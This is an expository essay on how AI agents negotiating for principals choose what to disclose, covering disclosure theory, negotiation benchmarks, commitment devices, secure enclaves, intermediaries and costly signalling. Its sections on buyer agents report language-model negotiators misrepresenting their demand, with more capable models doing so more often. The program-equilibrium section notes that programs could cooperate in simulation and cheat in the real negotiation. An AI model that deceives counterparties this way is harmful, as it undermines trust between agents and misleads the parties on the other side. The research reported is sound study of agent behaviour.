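A buyer gains nothing by proving exactly how much a good is worth to it if the supplier then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, worked out what buyers can still achieve. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the supplier has no costs. Without any proof, the supplier charges 5 and half of buyers accept. Buyers gain 1.25 on average and the supplier gains 2.5.

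Suppose a buyer can either prove its exact value or say nothing. In one equilibrium, every buyer discloses and pays its full value, because the supplier would take silence to mean a value of 10. In another, every buyer stays silent and the supplier asks for 5. No equilibrium makes any buyer better off than it would be without proof, because the price for silent buyers can't be below 5. If it were, every buyer with a value above 5 would stay silent rather than disclose and pay its full value, and the supplier would earn more by raising the price to 5.

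Partial disclosure can help. Suppose a buyer can also prove that its value lies in a certain range. Buyers with values from 5 to 10 prove that range, buyers with values from 2.5 to 5 prove theirs, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above it. The supplier charges each group the lowest value in its range. In the top group, a price of 5 earns the supplier 5 per buyer because everyone buys, whereas at a price of 6 only 80 percent would buy and the supplier would earn 4.8 per buyer.

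| What buyers can prove | Buyers' average gain | Supplier's average gain | Buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Exact value, and all disclose | 0 | 5.00 | 100% |
| A range | 1.67 | 3.33 | 100% |

Buyers with values above 5 pay the same as they would without proof. The improvement comes from buyers with lower values, who could not afford the single price of 5. A buyer with a value of 7 would like to join a cheaper group but can't prove a false claim about its value. If it offers an unusual proof, such as that its value is between 6.5 and 7.5, the supplier assumes the highest value the proof allows and asks for 7.5.

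This arrangement doesn't unravel, because a buyer at the bottom of a range has no reason to prove its exact value. If it proved a value of exactly 5, it would still pay 5. A zero-knowledge proof could supply the evidence, but buyers and suppliers must agree on which ranges to use. A marketplace for AI agents could fix the ranges in advance and carry no other proofs.

Without such coordination, the outcome is hard to predict. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) considers buyers who can prove any true statement about their value, including that it lies in one of several separate ranges. In the example above, these buyers' average gain could be anything from 0 to almost 2.5, depending on which equilibrium the parties reach. Some of these equilibria leave buyers worse off than if they could prove nothing.

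The result applies beyond prices. It requires that the sender never gains by revealing everything, that every possible message has one type nobody would want to be mistaken for, and that small changes in belief don't change the receiver's choices too much. Suppose no money changes hands, and the first hospital proposes how many patients the second should take in and wants the number as high as possible. The second would ideally take four, and it can refuse the proposal and take none. If it proves that four is its ideal, the first hospital proposes eight, which the second finds just as bad as none, so the second has good reason to be vague.

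The result also requires that no single type be very likely, and the sale of the spare generator violates this condition. The generator costs the supplier 1, and buyers value it at 9 with probability 0.3 and at 3 otherwise. The supplier will ask a mixed group for 3 only if at most a quarter of the group values the generator at 9. To lower the share from 0.3 to a quarter, some of these higher-value buyers would have to identify themselves and pay 9 while the others paid 3. None would volunteer, so no form of proof benefits the buyer here.

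Proof could still prevent the expected waste of 1.4. If a buyer with a value of 3 proves it, the supplier asks for 3 and the sale goes through. The buyer neither gains nor loses by proving it. *From Design to Disclosure* shows that if buyers tell the whole truth unless they have a reason not to, no profitable sale fails. An AI agent with even a slight preference for honesty would behave this way, and the supplier would gain the whole 1.4.

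Competition between suppliers helps the buyer considerably. Ali and colleagues place one supplier at each end of a line, at −1 and 1, with the buyer somewhere between them. The buyer pays a transport cost equal to its distance from the supplier it chooses, and the suppliers have no production costs. If the buyer can't prove its location, both suppliers charge 2, so a hospital at 0.8 buys from the nearer one and pays 2.2 in total, including 0.2 for transport.

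If the hospital can prove its position, it does best to prove it only to the farther supplier. That supplier learns that it can compete only with a very low price, so it cuts its price to 0. The nearer supplier realises that the hospital has a cheap alternative and charges 1, so the hospital pays 1.2. A hospital in the middle proves its position to both suppliers, and its total cost falls from 3 to 1. Every buyer gains, even though each proof reveals either everything or nothing.

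An agent negotiating with several suppliers should therefore disclose its preferences to those it is least likely to buy from. It loses this advantage if the suppliers share what they learn or if the same company operates their agents.

### Evidence that exposes a weakness

The record that proves a hospital has seven hours of fuel left also shows how soon it must buy more. This does no harm if the generator's holder only decides where to place it. But if the holder also sells fuel, it could charge the hospital more, and the higher price may offset the benefit of getting the generator.

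Suppose a claimant that proves a need of x then pays the holder extra for fuel, an amount worth kx in generator time. If k is 0.3, the claimant keeps 0.7x, and unraveling still occurs because if claimants with needs up to t stayed silent, each would get t/2, and those with needs near t would gain by disclosing. If k is 0.6, everyone may stay silent, because each claimant then gets 5, and even one with a need of 10 would keep only 4 after disclosing. Full disclosure is also possible at this k, because a holder that expects everyone to disclose will lend nothing to a silent claimant. A cost that rises with need can therefore leave disclosure complete or eliminate it, whereas a fixed cost keeps only the least needy silent.

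A claimant could try to disclose its record only if the holder agrees not to use it to set prices. It could also show the record only to the agent that allocates generators, if it can trust that agent not to share it with the agent that sells fuel.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests whether AI agents protect the people they negotiate for, includes a similar conflict over a medical bill. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes a patient, Ethan, who owes a hospital $5,450. The hospital takes 55 percent off for low-income patients who document their pay, so Ethan's agent has reason to share his pay stubs if he agrees, although they also reveal his employer. The hospital's agent then asks, as if it were routine, about savings and recent windfalls. Ethan has just inherited $41,730 and has told his agent not to mention it.

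The question is reasonable, but an agent that answers it fails the test. Ethan could pay the whole bill from savings, so his genuine pay stubs make him look needier than he is. An agent's duty to keep its principal's information confidential can conflict with the other side's interest in knowing all the relevant facts. The same conflict arises when a hospital reveals its fuel reserve but hides that a tanker is due in three hours.

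### What disclosure costs in a test built to punish it

The test combines 252 situations, such as refund disputes and rent renewals, with seven versions of the other side's tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The other side is a fixed program that makes an opening offer and concedes step by step toward a hidden limit. Relevant evidence, such as a receipt, raises that limit. If the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the program offers exactly those terms and stops conceding. If the agent admits to a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to settle, the program concedes at most half of what it could.

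Liu ran a simple rule-based agent that shared harmless evidence and never revealed a weakness. It averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best achievable outcome. After Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00.

This fall results from how Liu programmed the other side, so it doesn't show how real counterparties behave. Liu made the other side exploit every disclosure, and calls it harsher than current language models, which often fail to use a limit they know. Liu also wrote the rule that good evidence brings better offers. The test can therefore show how often agents disclose something that a ruthless opponent would exploit, but not whether AI holders reward proof of need.

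In tests of 17 open models across 1,435 scenarios, agents stated their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model. They revealed a deadline or another weakness far less often, in at most 13 percent of cases. In one dispute over an internet bill, an agent asked for a credit of $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless it got at least $145. The agent meant to sound firm, but $145 was its principal's limit, and the threat revealed to the provider that it didn't need to offer more. The provider paid $145.

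For two small models, Liu edited the agent's first message to include a sentence revealing its limit. In cases where the agent hadn't disclosed its limit unprompted and the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, the sentence lowered the result by about 0.3.

Secrecy had a drawback too. Liu gave one model detailed instructions to treat the other side as an adversarial stranger and protect all private information. It then revealed a secret in 35 percent of negotiations, down from 54 percent, but reached a deal in only 26 percent, down from 59 percent. An agent that withholds everything may withhold the evidence that would have won it a concession. All the models had at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu switched off extended reasoning where possible, so stronger agents may manage this trade-off better.

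### What buyers' agents say about their demand

Negotiations with language models on both sides of a sale are a more natural test of what agents choose to reveal. Liang and Xu ran supply-chain negotiations in which the buyer's agent knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller's agent considered both equally likely. Buyers with high demand had a reason to hide it because they had more to gain from a deal. They could say anything about their demand but had no documents to prove it.

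Another language model classified the buyers' messages in 2,158 negotiations. The table shows the average share of a buyer's messages in each category.

| Content of the message | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated true demand directly | 27.2% | 21.3% |
| Implied true demand | 21.0% | 30.8% |
| Posed as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Revealed nothing about demand | 47.8% | 46.5% |

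High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones more often than the reverse, as theory predicts, but they did so rarely. They told the truth in almost half of their messages, although doing so weakened their position. At these rates, about 93 percent of messages indicating low demand are true, so a seller would have been right to believe most of them even though it couldn't check them.

A message that revealed nothing about demand should have raised the seller's estimate of the probability of high demand only from 50 to 51 percent. A seller's agent that took such a message as a sign of high demand, as it should when buyers can prove low demand, would have been wrong about nearly half of the buyers that withheld.

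The buyers' private reasoning showed more calculation than their messages did. When the classifier's input also included this reasoning, it classified 13.8 percent of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pass as low-demand buyers, against 1.3 percent for the opposite pretence. Some did this by ordering less. High-demand buyers ordered 74 units on average, although 80 would have maximised joint profit.

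Across both types of buyer combined, the most capable models pretended in this way in 11.1 percent of turns, compared with 4.5 percent for the weakest. A single model labelled the turns and no human checked the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. If pretence keeps rising with capability, sellers will have less reason to believe what buyers' agents say.

### Agents that act more patient than their principals

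A buyer with a deadline can conceal its urgency without saying anything false, by writing more patience into its agent's prompt.

Liang and Xu assigned each side a number for patience. At a patience of 0.9, a deal loses 10 percent of its value with each further round of offers, and at 0.4 it loses 60 percent. When the buyer's agent had a patience of 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40 percent of the gain. When the numbers were swapped, the buyer got 71 percent. Theory predicts 13 and 91 percent, a much wider gap, so impatience reduced an agent's share less than it would have against a perfectly rational opponent.

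The researchers then asked whether a principal should state its true patience in the prompt. They held the other side's patience at 0.9, tried three settings for the principal's own agent, and valued the results by how much the principal actually loses from delay. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each kind of instruction.

| Principal's true patience | Role | True patience best | Acting more patient best | Acting less patient best |
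|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | not tested | 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | not tested | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Feigning patience usually helped sellers who were in more of a hurry. For buyers, the best instruction depended on the model. GPT-5.2 got better results for a hurried buyer by acting patient, while two Gemini models did better by acting even more hurried than their principal was. Some buyers gained from appearing impatient because they reached more agreements or settled sooner. A principal can't assume, without testing its own agent, that feigning patience will help. The researchers also picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the benefit.

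Both agents in these experiments knew the two patience settings and had no reason to doubt them. The results therefore show what a principal gains by pretending to be patient when the other side believes it. The study did not test whether an agent can detect hidden urgency from how its opponent bargains.

AI agents lose less time than people do by pretending they aren't in a hurry. Human negotiators who do this may use up days that they can't spare. Agents exchange offers in seconds, so a hospital that needs a generator by tonight can let its agent hold out for many rounds. Delays outside the conversation, such as waiting for a manager's approval, may matter more than the time spent exchanging offers.

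If suppliers know that principals can choose any patience setting, they can infer little about a deadline from how calm an agent seems. A supplier could ask for evidence that the hospital is in no hurry, but even a hospital with plenty of time can rarely prove that it has no deadline.

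## Disclosure that depends on what the other agent does

A claimant may withhold its records because the holder could exploit them. It might share them if the holder first bound itself not to exploit them. An ordinary promise is not enough, since the holder could break it after reading the records. But an AI agent is a program, and a claimant that can read the holder's program may be able to check what the holder will do.

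*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds a theory on this possibility. In its model, each player hands its decisions to a commitment device, a rule that takes the other players' devices as input and determines who learns the player's type and how the player acts. A player can therefore choose a device that reveals its type only to players whose devices reveal theirs and act as agreed. The device keeps the type secret from any other player and punishes that player.

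### An inspection that reveals too much

In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. One, the rival, proposes a split, and the other, the defender, either accepts it or goes to war. The rival doesn't know whether the defender's army is weak or strong. Suppose a weak army would win with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the rival thinks the army is strong with probability 0.6.

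A weak defender expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, and a strong one expects 0.6. If the rival offers 0.6, both types accept and the rival keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, only a weak defender accepts. The rival then keeps 0.8 when the defender is weak and expects 0.2 from a war when the defender is strong, or 0.44 on average. The rival therefore offers 0.2, and a strong defender goes to war.

A strong defender could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If the rival attacks the weak point, it gains 0.1 and the defender loses 0.15. If it attacks the other site, the rival loses 0.2. The rival would therefore attack after an inspection but not on a guess.

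| If the army is strong | Defender gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so war | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Inspection under mutual commitments | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The defender refuses an unconditional inspection because it would rather fight. Under mutual commitments, it admits inspectors only if the rival's device will offer a share equal to the army's chance of winning and will not attack the weak point. Both countries then do better than in a war. The rival gets 0.46 on average, including the cases in which the army turns out to be weak, which is slightly more than before.

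The hospitals could face the same problem. Suppose the first hospital, which holds the spare generator, also sells the second hospital two drugs. The second hospital's stock records prove that its backup has failed, but they also show which drug is about to run out. The hospitals' agreement settles where the generator goes but doesn't set drug prices. The first hospital could overcharge by 10 in total if it knew which drug was short. It doesn't guess, because it would lose 12 in sales if it raised the price of the wrong drug.

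A hospital with high need would gain a generator worth 9 by showing its records but lose 10 in overcharges, so it keeps them private. The generator then stays where it is, and the average gain of 1.2 is lost. A commitment device lets the hospital send its records only to an agent that has committed to place the generator by need and leave drug prices alone. The first hospital loses no profit by committing, because it would never see the records otherwise.

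The second hospital wouldn't need a condition if it could prove the failure without showing its drug stocks. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the defender could likewise avoid war if it could prove its strength without revealing anything else. Conditional disclosure is useful when the two kinds of information can't be separated. AI agents may often be in this position, because showing their source code or neural network weights may expose whatever else those contain.

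### Which outcomes become possible

Let t be the list of all players' types. A joint plan μ(t) assigns each player an action for every possible t. Player j expects a payoff of xⱼ(tⱼ) from the plan when its type is tⱼ. A set of payoffs is feasible if some plan produces it.

The payoffs must also be at least as good as punishment. Let τ be a plan that the other players can carry out against player j. It may depend on their own types but not on j's. For some such τ, every type of player j must satisfy

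xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ the maximum over j's actions a of E[uⱼ(t, a, τ)]

where uⱼ is j's payoff and E is the average over the other players' types. In words, each type gets at least as much from the agreement as it could secure for itself while the others punished it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game are exactly those that meet these two conditions. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. It builds on a 2013 theorem by Françoise Forges, in which players can make commitments but can't prove their types. Forges therefore needed a third condition, incentive compatibility: for every false type s that player j might report,

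xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ E[uⱼ(t, μ(s, the others' types))]

The sale of the spare generator shows what changes without this condition. An even split of the gain isn't incentive compatible, because a buyer who values the generator at 9 gains 4 by admitting it and 7 by claiming to value it at 3. But if types are verifiable, the buyer can only disclose its true value of 9 or disclose nothing, and the supplier's device refuses to sell to a buyer that discloses nothing. The buyer therefore discloses its value, and every sale goes through.

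Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that neither party can prove its value. In their example, a seller with a value of 0.5 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 failed to trade. With commitment devices, the seller and buyer could disclose these values and trade at 0.6.

To prove the theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton construct a device d for everyone to use. It reveals its user's type only to players who also use d. It carries out the user's part of μ if everyone uses d, and the user's part of the punishment otherwise.

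When everyone uses d, all players learn all types, so they can follow the plan. If player j alone switches to another device, the others still reveal their types to each other and can coordinate the punishment, while j learns none of their types. Whatever j does next, it can expect at most the right-hand side of the punishment condition, which is at most xⱼ(tⱼ). No type gains by switching, so everyone using d is an equilibrium.

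Conversely, no equilibrium can violate the punishment condition. The others' devices must respond somehow to a player who commits to nothing, and this response is a possible punishment plan. If the condition failed, a player of some type could do better against that plan than in the supposed equilibrium, so it would refuse to commit and take its best action.

The punishment condition still excludes some outcomes. An owner free to keep its generator can always secure a benefit of 5, so no threat in this game will make it give the generator away for nothing. The hospitals can move it without payment only because they agreed beforehand to place it where it brings the most benefit.

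### Programs that simulate each other

If each of two agents discloses only when the other does, neither can decide first. The device d avoids this problem by checking whether the other device is identical to itself, rather than how it will behave. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other program's code matches its own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such programs CliqueBots. One extra space in one program's code is enough to make both defect, and agents that hospitals bought from different developers would never have matching code.

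*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a more robust program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. With an ε of 0.01, this takes about 100 levels on average. Each program above that level then copies the cooperation, so both original programs cooperate. With the same ε, the ε-grounded Fair Bot defects 99 percent of the time against a program that always defects.

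Oesterheld also proved that this program cooperates with programs that instead search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate, so developers would not all have to use the same method.

Private information makes the simulations harder to stop. A program must check both whether its counterpart would disclose its type and whether it would act as agreed, so each simulation can start two more. If each one stopped independently with probability 0.01, their number would tend to grow without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore have all simulations at the same level share one random number. Every simulation stops once the numbers at two successive levels both fall below ε, which is certain to happen eventually. The design hides the level from the programs, because otherwise a program could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real negotiation.

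Because the program sometimes cooperates outright, a player may gain a little by cheating. With probability (1 − ε)², neither of the first two levels triggers outright cooperation, and the program punishes anyone who departs from the agreement. Otherwise, a cheat might get as much as u, the highest payoff in the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that cheating therefore gains a player at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), which is about 0.2 if u is 10 and ε is 0.01.

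A smaller ε reduces this gain but lengthens the computation. At an ε of 0.01, it takes about 10,100 levels on average before two successive levels stop, and the number of simulations can double at each level. At an ε of 0.1, the average is 110 levels, but an agent could gain up to 2.3 by cheating. Even 110 doublings would produce far more simulations than any computer could run, so working programs would have to store and reuse results.

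### Where the assumptions are weak

The theorem requires every type to have proof of its type, including types with low need. In the sale, a buyer with a value of 3 must be able to prove that it has no urgent use for the generator, which is often impossible. Forgery is especially damaging here because the outcomes the theorem adds are exactly those in which some type would profit by passing as another.

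Each agent must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A secure enclave can show which program it has loaded, but knowing what that program will do is harder. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that a strategy stored in a neural network is a long list of numbers that other agents can't interpret. They had agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which a language model then read to work out a response. This worked in simple coordination games and in a small simulated world where agents gather food together. But the model's reading is approximate, and no procedure can determine the behavior of every possible program. A dishonest developer could deliberately write code that the model misreads.

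Reading an agent's code may itself reveal its private data. If a hospital's stock records are part of its agent's program, the other side learns them before committing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private data separately from the code that governs strategy.

Punishment must be automatic even when it hurts the punisher. In the sale, the supplier's device must turn away a buyer who discloses nothing, even if that buyer offers 8 for a generator that costs the supplier 1. A supplier that can override its agent will be tempted to accept, and buyers who expect this won't disclose. Automatic punishment can also harm honest buyers, since a hospital whose agent crashed during the exchange might look like a cheat and be refused a generator its patients need.

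Finally, the players must agree on one of the many outcomes that the theorem allows. Without commitment devices, the supplier asks for 9 and gains 2.4 on average, while an even split of the gain would give it only 1.9. Its agent might therefore insist that a buyer with a value of 9 pay 6 and one with a value of 3 pay 2.5, which would earn it 2.55 on average. If the buyer's agent accepts only an even split, each program treats the other as a cheat, no sale happens, and the two sides lose the expected gain of 3.8. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this problem among the obstacles and describe their framework as an ideal that no current institution or AI system achieves.

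### Negotiating inside an enclave

They also sketch a more practical arrangement, in which agents send copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can't act outside it. If one of them tries to send out information that its counterpart refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of a similar arrangement for inventors, using a secure enclave as the box. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the investor has seen it, the inventor can't take it back. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this dilemma in the 1960s.

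In their model, an idea is worth ω with an investor's help and a fraction α of that without it. If the inventor shows the idea, the investor can use it without paying, so the inventor shows nothing and gets αω. With an enclave, the negotiation has four steps:

1. The inventor gives the idea to an agent in the enclave, and the investor gives another agent a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, which assesses it.
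3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything.

The inventor now has no reason to hold anything back. If the agents split the gain evenly, the price is ω(1 + α)/2. For an idea worth 0.8 with help and 0.32 without it, the price is 0.56 and the investor keeps 0.24.

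Enclaves can be broken into, so Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a valuable secret among several providers. Suppose k providers would have to collude to steal it, the owner detects each breach with probability p, and each provider incurs a penalty C if the theft is detected. Theft is then unprofitable if the secret is worth less than kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.2, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to a quarter of the penalty, and three providers with one worth up to 2.9 times the penalty.

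The agents also make mistakes, but a budget cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one example, the arrangement stayed profitable for the investor with payment errors of up to 0.6 with the cap, compared with 0.4 without it.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less, but the buyer would have to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, obtains proof of lifting power and low fuel consumption, and receives an elephant, which meets both requirements. Likewise, a holder that asks only about the hospital's fuel reserve may not learn that a tanker is due in three hours. Inside an enclave, the holder's agent could read the hospital's entire file and notice the delivery.

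The enclave could then release only the decision about where the generator goes. Whenever the generator moved, the first hospital would still learn that the second's need was high, but not which drug was running out. This prevents exploitation but not false claims. An agent can often judge an invention by examining it, but from inside the enclave it can't tell whether a hospital's records are true. Deletion also removes evidence the holder might later have used to show that the claim was false.

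### How agents respond to signs of secrecy

An enclave encourages disclosure only if the agents inside it believe they are protected. A language model runs the same way on any computer, so it must rely on its prompt and tools for information about whether it is in an enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tests how models respond to this information.

Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about an invention. The researchers ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four kinds of evidence about security, for 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the ten models, scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

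| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the check fails | 0.091 |

The unsupported statement raised disclosure by almost half, although anyone who writes the prompt can include it. Confirmation added little on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Compared with the statement alone, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, hardly affected GPT-5.2's, and cut GPT-4o's by about 71 percent. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40 to 99 percent.

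Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but can't reliably recognise safety. But none of the agents was actually in an enclave, and the check was a simulated tool that reported success or failure. A model can't tell such a report from a forged one, so caution after a successful check isn't necessarily a mistake. Disclosing more because of a bare assertion is harder to defend, since a dishonest supplier could make the same assertion to get a hospital's stock records.

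A hospital can avoid relying on the model's judgment by having ordinary software check the processor's signature and give the agent the records only if the check succeeds. The agent might still be too guarded once it has them. In an earlier trial that Bottazzi and Park describe, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and betray alliances. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances when their negotiations had this kind of protection than when they didn't.

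### Committing to forget

Deletion can also be useful in its own right. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies players who can commit to forget something they have learned, when the other players can see that they have forgotten it. People can't do this, but an AI agent can if an enclave holds the only copy of what it learned and then erases it.

In one of the paper's examples, two countries let each other's generals inspect their military bases. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither country can use it in an attack. In the hospitals' case, the first hospital's agent would read the stock records, decide where the generator goes, and then, before anyone set drug prices, forget which drug was short.

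A seller can earn more by forgetting what a customer did. Suppose a shop offers a customer the same product on two days, and the customer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 that day, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer anticipates this and buys on the first day only if they value the product at 0.6 or more. Over the two days, the shop earns an average of 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If it forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 in total, because the customer no longer has a reason to hide a high value.

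Forgetting protects a claimant only if the harmful use of the information comes after the useful one. It doesn't protect a buyer whose proof of urgency raises the price in the same conversation. Forgetting also requires that no copy survives elsewhere, which depends on the hardware. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that extracted secrets from enclaves by observing the timing of a processor's operations or its pattern of memory use.

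### An intermediary that hears both sides

The two sides could instead confide in a third agent that keeps their secrets and proposes a deal. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested such an intermediary on people in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. A fiduciary has a duty to act in another's interest, and here the language model was supposed to serve both parties.

One study recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each negotiator privately after the pair had reached a deal. A second step combined the interviews into a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both negotiators accepted it. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it post-settlement settlement.

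Disclosing a need is safer once the price is fixed. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent product launch hides this while the price is open, but can later disclose the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94 percent of winners afterward.

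Both parties accepted the revised agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. The revision left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms on matters such as payment, timing and technical help with the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements contained any terms besides the price. Participants who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. Older software for the same purpose achieved much less. In one study, 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved the deal.

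The higher ratings may partly reflect the attention participants got in an interview or the pleasant framing of a second offer, since the comparison group received neither. Participants also reported only how they felt about their agreements and never had to live with the terms. They were people negotiating for a bonus of up to $3, and they were told they weren't competing for it. AI agents instructed to win might be less open with an intermediary.

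The experiment also did not test whether the participants told the intermediary the truth. A fixed price removes the reason to hide urgency, but not the reason to exaggerate it to get better terms. If the hospitals used an intermediary to place the generator, a hospital with low need would still gain 3 by claiming high need, so the intermediary would have to ask for records, as the holder does. It could read them without revealing which drug was short.

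The parties must also trust whoever runs the intermediary. Yang and Nyarko discuss the legal objection that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They consider it less serious for a service that handles a single transaction and doesn't sell what it learns. In the hospitals' case, the intermediary's operator would know which drug the second hospital was about to run out of, and a contract or an enclave would have to prevent the operator from telling the seller.

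## Signals that cost something to send

A hospital that can't prove its need may still be able to show it by giving something up. If asking for the generator means giving up more than the generator is worth to a hospital with low need, only a hospital with high need will ask. A less needy hospital could also ask, but it would end up worse off. Economists first developed this idea for job applicants, and biologists later adapted it to young birds that beg for food.

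### Signals of quality and signals of need

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked why employers pay more for education that may teach nothing useful. Suppose an employer pays 2 to workers it thinks are able and 1 to everyone else. A year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If the employer treats 18 months of study as a signal of ability, an able worker spends 0.75 to earn 1 more, while a less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise. Only able workers study, because it costs them less, so the employer is right to pay more to those who do.

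Filling in a form or paying a fee is at least as hard for a hospital in need as for anyone else, but the hospital gains more from a successful request. In 1991 the biologist Charles Godfray based a model of begging chicks on this difference in benefit. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) explains that a chick's condition in the model affects how much it benefits from food but not what it loses by begging.

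In Godfray's numerical example, each unit of food that a parent gives away lowers its own later breeding success by 0.08. The parent counts the chick's benefit at half its own, so it wants to stop feeding when another unit would bring the chick only 0.16. The chick counts the parent's loss at half, so it wants the feeding to continue until another unit would bring it only 0.04. If the begging needed to get each further unit reduces the chick's benefit by 0.12, the chick will also stop at 0.16, and the two no longer disagree. Hungrier chicks will bear a greater loss from begging because they gain more from the food.

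### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991, the biologist John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a single yes-or-no decision in a game he named after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan soldier and poet. In the story, which the University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game* summarises, the wounded Sidney must decide whether to keep his last water or give it to a wounded soldier who begs for it.

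Suppose a needy claimant gains a from the water and a less needy one gains b, while the holder loses d by giving it up. Each side counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction r of its own. Among animals, r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for a parent and its young. Asking costs c, and the holder gives the water only to claimants that ask. Nobody wants to depart from honest signalling if four conditions hold:

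- A needy claimant asks. It gains a, pays c and counts the holder's loss as rd, so c must be below a − rd.
- A less needy claimant stays silent. This requires c to be above b − rd.
- The holder gives when asked, which requires ra to be above d. The cost c doesn't enter because the claimant has already paid it.
- The holder keeps the water when nobody asks, which requires rb to be below d.

For example, let r be 1/2, a be 0.9, b be 0.3 and d be 0.4. The holder wants to help a needy claimant, because ra (0.45) is more than d, but not a less needy one, because rb (0.15) is less than d. Claims are then honest if asking lowers the claimant's payoff by between 0.1 and 0.7. If b were only 0.15, a less needy claimant would not want to take the water from the holder, so claims could be honest even if asking did not lower the claimant's payoff.

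### What honesty costs the hospitals

In the generator case, the agreement makes the holder's agent count the other hospital's benefit in full, so its r is 1. It hands over the generator for a need of 9 but keeps it for a need of 3, because its own hospital loses 5 by giving it up. The claimant's agent cares only about its own hospital, so its r is 0. The cost of asking must therefore lie between 3 and 9.

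If asking costs 3, a hospital with low need gains nothing by asking, and we can assume it stays silent. The generator moves in three encounters out of ten, and the claimant bears the cost of 3 each time, so the average gain falls from 1.2 to 1.2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.3. If asking costs between 4 and 9, the claims are still honest, but the average gain is negative, as it was for proof at the same cost.

Proof of need can cost very little, because a hospital with low need can't obtain it however much it spends. A signal that hospitals with high and low need can both send has to cost at least what the low-need hospital would gain by lying.

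The required cost is lower if the claimant's agent gives some weight to the other hospital's loss. With a weight of 0.2, a cost of 2 is enough and the average gain rises to 0.6. With a weight of 0.6, no cost is needed, which matches the earlier result for unsupported claims.

### When silence is better

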